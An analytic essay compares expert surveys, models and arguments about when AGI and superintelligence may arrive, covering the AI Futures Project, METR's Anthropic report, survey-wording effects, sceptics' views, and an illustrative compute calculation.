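The panel forecast a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% chance of being true, so the overall chance of AGI is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If it rises steadily between those dates, it passes 50% in about 2057. This date is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

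The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, and in January 2026 the team's date for superintelligence was 2034. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was around 2030 before METR's report on Anthropic and is now 2027. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but dates that move by years within months are very uncertain, whatever model produced them. Quoting one without the month it was made can mislead.

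### A survey about superintelligence itself

The best-known survey with questions about superintelligence dates from 2012 and 2013, although it reappeared online in 2025. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied.

Survey respondents first estimated when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Then, assuming it would exist one day, they estimated how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within 30 years.

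| Group | Replies | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Superintelligence within 2 years of it | Within 30 years of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
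| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The overall 75% depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers, and they had chosen a field that aims to build general AI. The most-cited authors were evenly split on whether superintelligence would follow within 30 years, though only 29 of them answered. Müller and Bostrom had organised the conferences that the first two groups came from, so those respondents knew who was running the survey.

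Someone who gave the overall median answers would put the chance of superintelligence by 2070 at 37.5% (50% × 75%) or slightly more, since human-level AI could also arrive after 2040 and still lead to superintelligence by 2070. They would think a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within two years unlikely. The AI Futures Project now considers a jump that fast quite plausible, so the two sources differ on how long the jump would take as well as on when AGI will arrive.

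In the Cybernews poll, about six people said that superintelligence already exists. The poll defined it as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. Someone impressed by current models' recent work in mathematics could stretch that definition to fit them. Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the poll mostly shows that researchers' answers vary widely.

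### Forecasts of different events

Mowshowitz complains that people discuss how much time is left without saying what happens when it runs out. The AI Futures Project is more careful than most and distinguishes several milestones. A company has an *automated coder* once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A company with a *superhuman AI researcher* would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best people at virtually all tasks, and a *superintelligence* is much better.

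Other people often drop these distinctions when they repeat the forecasts. Mowshowitz calls the superhuman AI researcher a form of superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, summarises the November update as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, although the 35–65% refers to top-expert-dominating AI. That system would qualify as superintelligent on Morris and colleagues' scale, but a single copy would fail Genewein and colleagues' proposed test, which requires beating tens of thousands of experts.

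Other forecasts include requirements that have little to do with research. To count as a general AI system on Metaculus, a machine must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date by years. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AI that beat good professionals in every office job except one would not count as AGI.

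Some of the most alarming recent statements are about possible disasters rather than capability milestones. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. An AI system well short of superintelligence might be enough for either.

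Clark and the institute's median expert could therefore both be right. AI might build its own successor in 2028 and still fall short of a good professional in some occupation until 2050. But anyone who believes both has to explain why such a system would need another 22 years to match good professionals in every occupation.

### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts asked its respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every occupation. The median dates were 2042 and 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Instead it is 56 years later. In the 2023 round, the gap was 69 years.

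The survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and phrasing probably contribute. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about a real surgeon may remind them of difficulties that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. If so, the later date reflects more thought. But the survey can't establish that, and its respondents gave incompatible answers to almost the same question.

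Even specialists mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the AI Impacts question as one about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That wording is Müller and Bostrom's, and it sets a much lower standard than the AI Impacts question does.

Analysts also have to turn individual answers into a single date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that AI Impacts' respondents each give three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves. A respondent whose last answer is a 20% chance within 50 years has said nothing about what happens after that. If the annual chance stays constant, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 155 years, but if the curve levels off below 50%,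 it never does. The method of combining answers also affects the date. Müller and Bostrom's median date for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people chose very distant years. Both figures leave out the seven people who answered "never".

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. After a reader objected, the institute corrected its report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, to match the question. The share and the probability can differ greatly. For example, an expert who is sure that the scenario won't happen should still answer 23% if they expect 23% of the panel to say it did.

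Researchers also disagree when the question is clear. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter put it at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower. Everybody knew which seven problems the question meant, so the spread must come from different expectations of the technology, not from the wording.

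### Whether language models are enough

The most optimistic forecasts assume that developers can reach the goal by improving current kinds of models. In the Cybernews poll, 19.4% of researchers thought current methods were enough for AGI, 26.2% thought they might be, and 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental discovery. But 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% gave one of these early dates and also thought a discovery was needed. Researchers who think AGI needs a discovery can still expect an early date for AGI, because somebody may make the discovery soon.

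Amodei, who has more inside knowledge than almost anyone, argues for short timelines. He says that performance has improved steadily with scale for more than a decade while critics named one barrier after another, and that AI now writes much of the code for its successors. In September he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

His company's record on dates gives some reason for caution. In early 2025 Anthropic said it expected powerful AI, with abilities like those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction precise enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance. Most Nobel-level work outside mathematics still seems beyond current systems, so Anthropic's date will probably prove too early. If it is wrong by only two or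 three years, it will still have been much closer than most academics' forecasts.

LeCun, who said in September that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, thinks they learn from the wrong material. He compares them with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Because the child learned how objects behave by watching them, LeCun concludes that text alone can't be enough.

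But people who are blind from birth receive almost none of that data and become just as intelligent. Most of what the eye sends also repeats what it sent a moment earlier, so counting bytes overstates how much there is to learn. LeCun's argument works better as an explanation of why robots are so clumsy. It supports a late date if the definition of superintelligence includes physical work, but a late date is much less certain if the definition covers only work on a computer.

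Marcus dismissed *AI 2027* as "a work of fiction", HotNews.ro reports. He has long argued that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. His opponents can point out that developers already connect language models to programming languages and proof checkers, which use such symbols and rules. If that is the combination Marcus was asking for, his objection no longer implies a delay. He could answer that a model with a calculator still doesn't understand what it is calculating. AI agents often fail in unfamiliar situations, which gives him some support.

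Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, is less sceptical. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He expected today's methods to achieve a lot, but he thought agents lacked basic abilities such as learning continuously from experience. He also cited his time at Tesla, where each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before. If each nine took two years, going from 90% to 99.99% would take six years.

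AI that can do engineering may shorten the time it takes to add each nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example). Developers can also have one model check another's work. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of cases and a checker catches 90% of those mistakes, the developers have gained a nine without improving the model. This works only when the checker makes different mistakes from the model and somebody can tell a good result from a bad one.

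### Whether faster research leads to still faster research

Kokotajlo's case for 2027 relies on recursive self-improvement. After METR's November report, his team used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent growth in research taste (the ability to choose worthwhile ideas and experiments) in a straight line gave July or September 2027, even if AI brought no further acceleration. Extending Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The team's full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

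The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures. If those overstate the acceleration, nearly all the dates are too early. The team also hasn't settled on why its own model failed to predict the acceleration. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for far more and better concrete evidence.

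Small differences in assumptions about feedback can lead to very different forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that people strongly disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that this leads to "vastly different predictions". For example, two forecasts could both start from a 50% horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and the recent doubling time of 4.7 months, but diverge because only one assumes that the doubling time will keep shrinking.

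| Horizon reached | Every doubling takes 4.7 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Early 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| 100 working years | Late 2031 | Spring 2029 |
| Infinite | Never | Spring 2030 |

The data so far can't reliably distinguish the two patterns, because METR's tests become unreliable at about 16 hours. Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would be enough to replace a software engineer.

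Many experts seem to expect the trend to slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours. The superforecasters said 2028. The horizon had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by May, and at the recent pace it would pass eight hours in November 2026. Most of the experts must have either expected progress to slow sharply soon or not extrapolated the trend.

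Tadepalli first wrote an explanation that largely confirmed METR's findings, but within weeks he became less comfortable with them. His main objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. People with long timelines usually accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that this is enough to produce AI that beats experts in every field, for instance because developers can't quickly collect data about other kinds of work. METR's evidence comes from AI research, so it can't resolve that disagreement. He also suspects that more compute for experiments caused part of the acceleration. If so, the pace will depend on how fast developers can add chips.

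The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as he wrote in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that developers made gains with little extra compute by expanding reinforcement learning from a tiny share of training compute, and that they can do this only once. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9%. If it already uses half, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

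METR's findings are a partial answer to Ord. According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that the speed-up at Anthropic didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Progress can therefore accelerate while training compute grows at its usual rate. That doesn't show what would happen if the growth stopped, which is what worries Ord. METR also saw no sign of significant bottlenecks, but Mowshowitz notes in his review of the report that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

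Researchers seem to disagree more about timing than about the steps involved. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described much the same sequence: AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a project, and finally runs whole research cycles. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it naturally followed, but they differed greatly on when it would happen and how quickly.

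### How slowly other work changes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the best-developed alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may eventually matter as much as electricity, but expect its effects to take decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate steps, and the later ones are slow. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

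Narayanan and Kapoor think that slow adoption limits how capable AI becomes. Much of what an expert knows isn't written down, and they argue that AI can learn it only by doing the work. Companies won't let AI do risky work until it has proved itself in safer work, so it learns only as fast as organisations come to trust it. If adoption didn't affect capability, its pace would have little bearing on when superintelligence will exist, since a machine could outperform every doctor before any hospital used it.

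People with short timelines reply that AI laboratories adopt new models at once and can test most of their work on a computer, so feedback within AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals. Once AI systems are good enough at research, they may also find ways to learn a job from much less practice. This is a reasonable hope, but there is little evidence for it yet. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case about jobs where mistakes are dangerous and results take years to appear.

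*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about ordinary work. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of language models on over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Abilities improved gradually across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

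Both camps can find support in this study. Progress looks steady, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but 2030 is soon. The study counts work as successful if its quality is minimally sufficient, which is far below the best expert's. It also covers only tasks that a language model could in principle do, so it can't show how quickly AI will learn to do other tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws on records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI can handle much shorter tasks in real research than in METR's tests. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

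Naam and METR's report on Anthropic cover different companies, so they may not contradict each other, though they seem to. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures. Perhaps Anthropic is accelerating faster than its rivals, or perhaps benchmark scores and employees' impressions make any company look faster than its task records do. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the same kind of data.

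### Who makes the forecasts

Employees of frontier developers have newer information than academics who see only public models. Anthropic employees with access to the company's best unreleased model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5.

The same employees have the strongest reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's review, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out, and a company that seems close to automating research is worth more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. He may well be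 right, but the redactions mean that investors, regulators and rival forecasters have to take the most important evidence on trust.

METR is independent of Anthropic but needs Anthropic's permission to see anything. Mother Jones reports that critics question whether a group that depends on a company's cooperation can act as a check on it. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones also describes the people who worry most about AI takeover as a small world. When several of them shorten their timelines within the same two weeks after reading the same report, their changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

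The AI Impacts survey may not represent AI researchers as a whole. It invited authors at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. People who find the subject exciting or frightening may have been the most willing to reply. The survey's organisers think researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the conferences and journals the survey sampled.

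Sceptics have interests too, though this doesn't show that any of them is wrong. LeCun has founded a company to develop the alternative to language models that he recommends. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising deep learning. Mechanize, whose co-founder Erdil expects AGI to take decades, sponsored Hanania's article *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, which defends the view that AI is a normal technology.

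Hanania observes that people on his side of the argument prefer market indicators, while those who expect enormous change listen to people in the industry. The two kinds of evidence can conflict for years without either being false, because insiders see a capability before customers pay for it. Insiders also see many promising results that never become useful products.

### The same money and dates decades apart

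Two people can agree about funding and still expect superintelligence at dates decades apart. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, both expect the largest training run to use four times as much compute each year until the end of 2028. After that, they expect spending to level off, so that compute grows only 1.5-fold a year as chips improve. They also expect algorithms to triple in efficiency each year until the end of 2028. If they are right, effective compute will by then be 144 times what it was at the end of 2026.

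Ana thinks today's kind of model is enough and that superintelligence needs 10,000 times the effective compute of 2026. She expects AI systems to do the research that developers can no longer hire people to do, so algorithms keep tripling in efficiency each year. Ben thinks current models are much further from the goal, which he thinks needs 10 million times the effective compute of 2026. He expects algorithmic progress to drop to 1.3-fold a year once hiring slows. He also thinks the resulting system will need ten years of practice at work that nobody can simulate.

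| Assumptions | Superintelligence arrives in |
|---|---|
| Ana's | 2031 |
| Ana's, with Ben's slower algorithms | 2035 |
| Ana's, with Ben's higher requirement | 2036 |
| Ana's, with both changes | 2045 |
| Ben's, including ten years of practice | 2055 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how disagreements combine. Slower progress in algorithms alone delays the date by about four years, and the higher requirement alone delays it by about five. Together they delay it by 14 years, because each extra step takes longer when progress is slow.

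Neither Ana nor Ben disputes the investment figures, so next year's wouldn't bring them closer to agreement. They could learn more by watching whether algorithms keep improving as fast when a developer stops adding staff, and whether models that get better at AI research also get better at jobs they weren't trained for. Their disagreement about the total requirement for superintelligence would be harder to resolve, because no superintelligence exists to measure.
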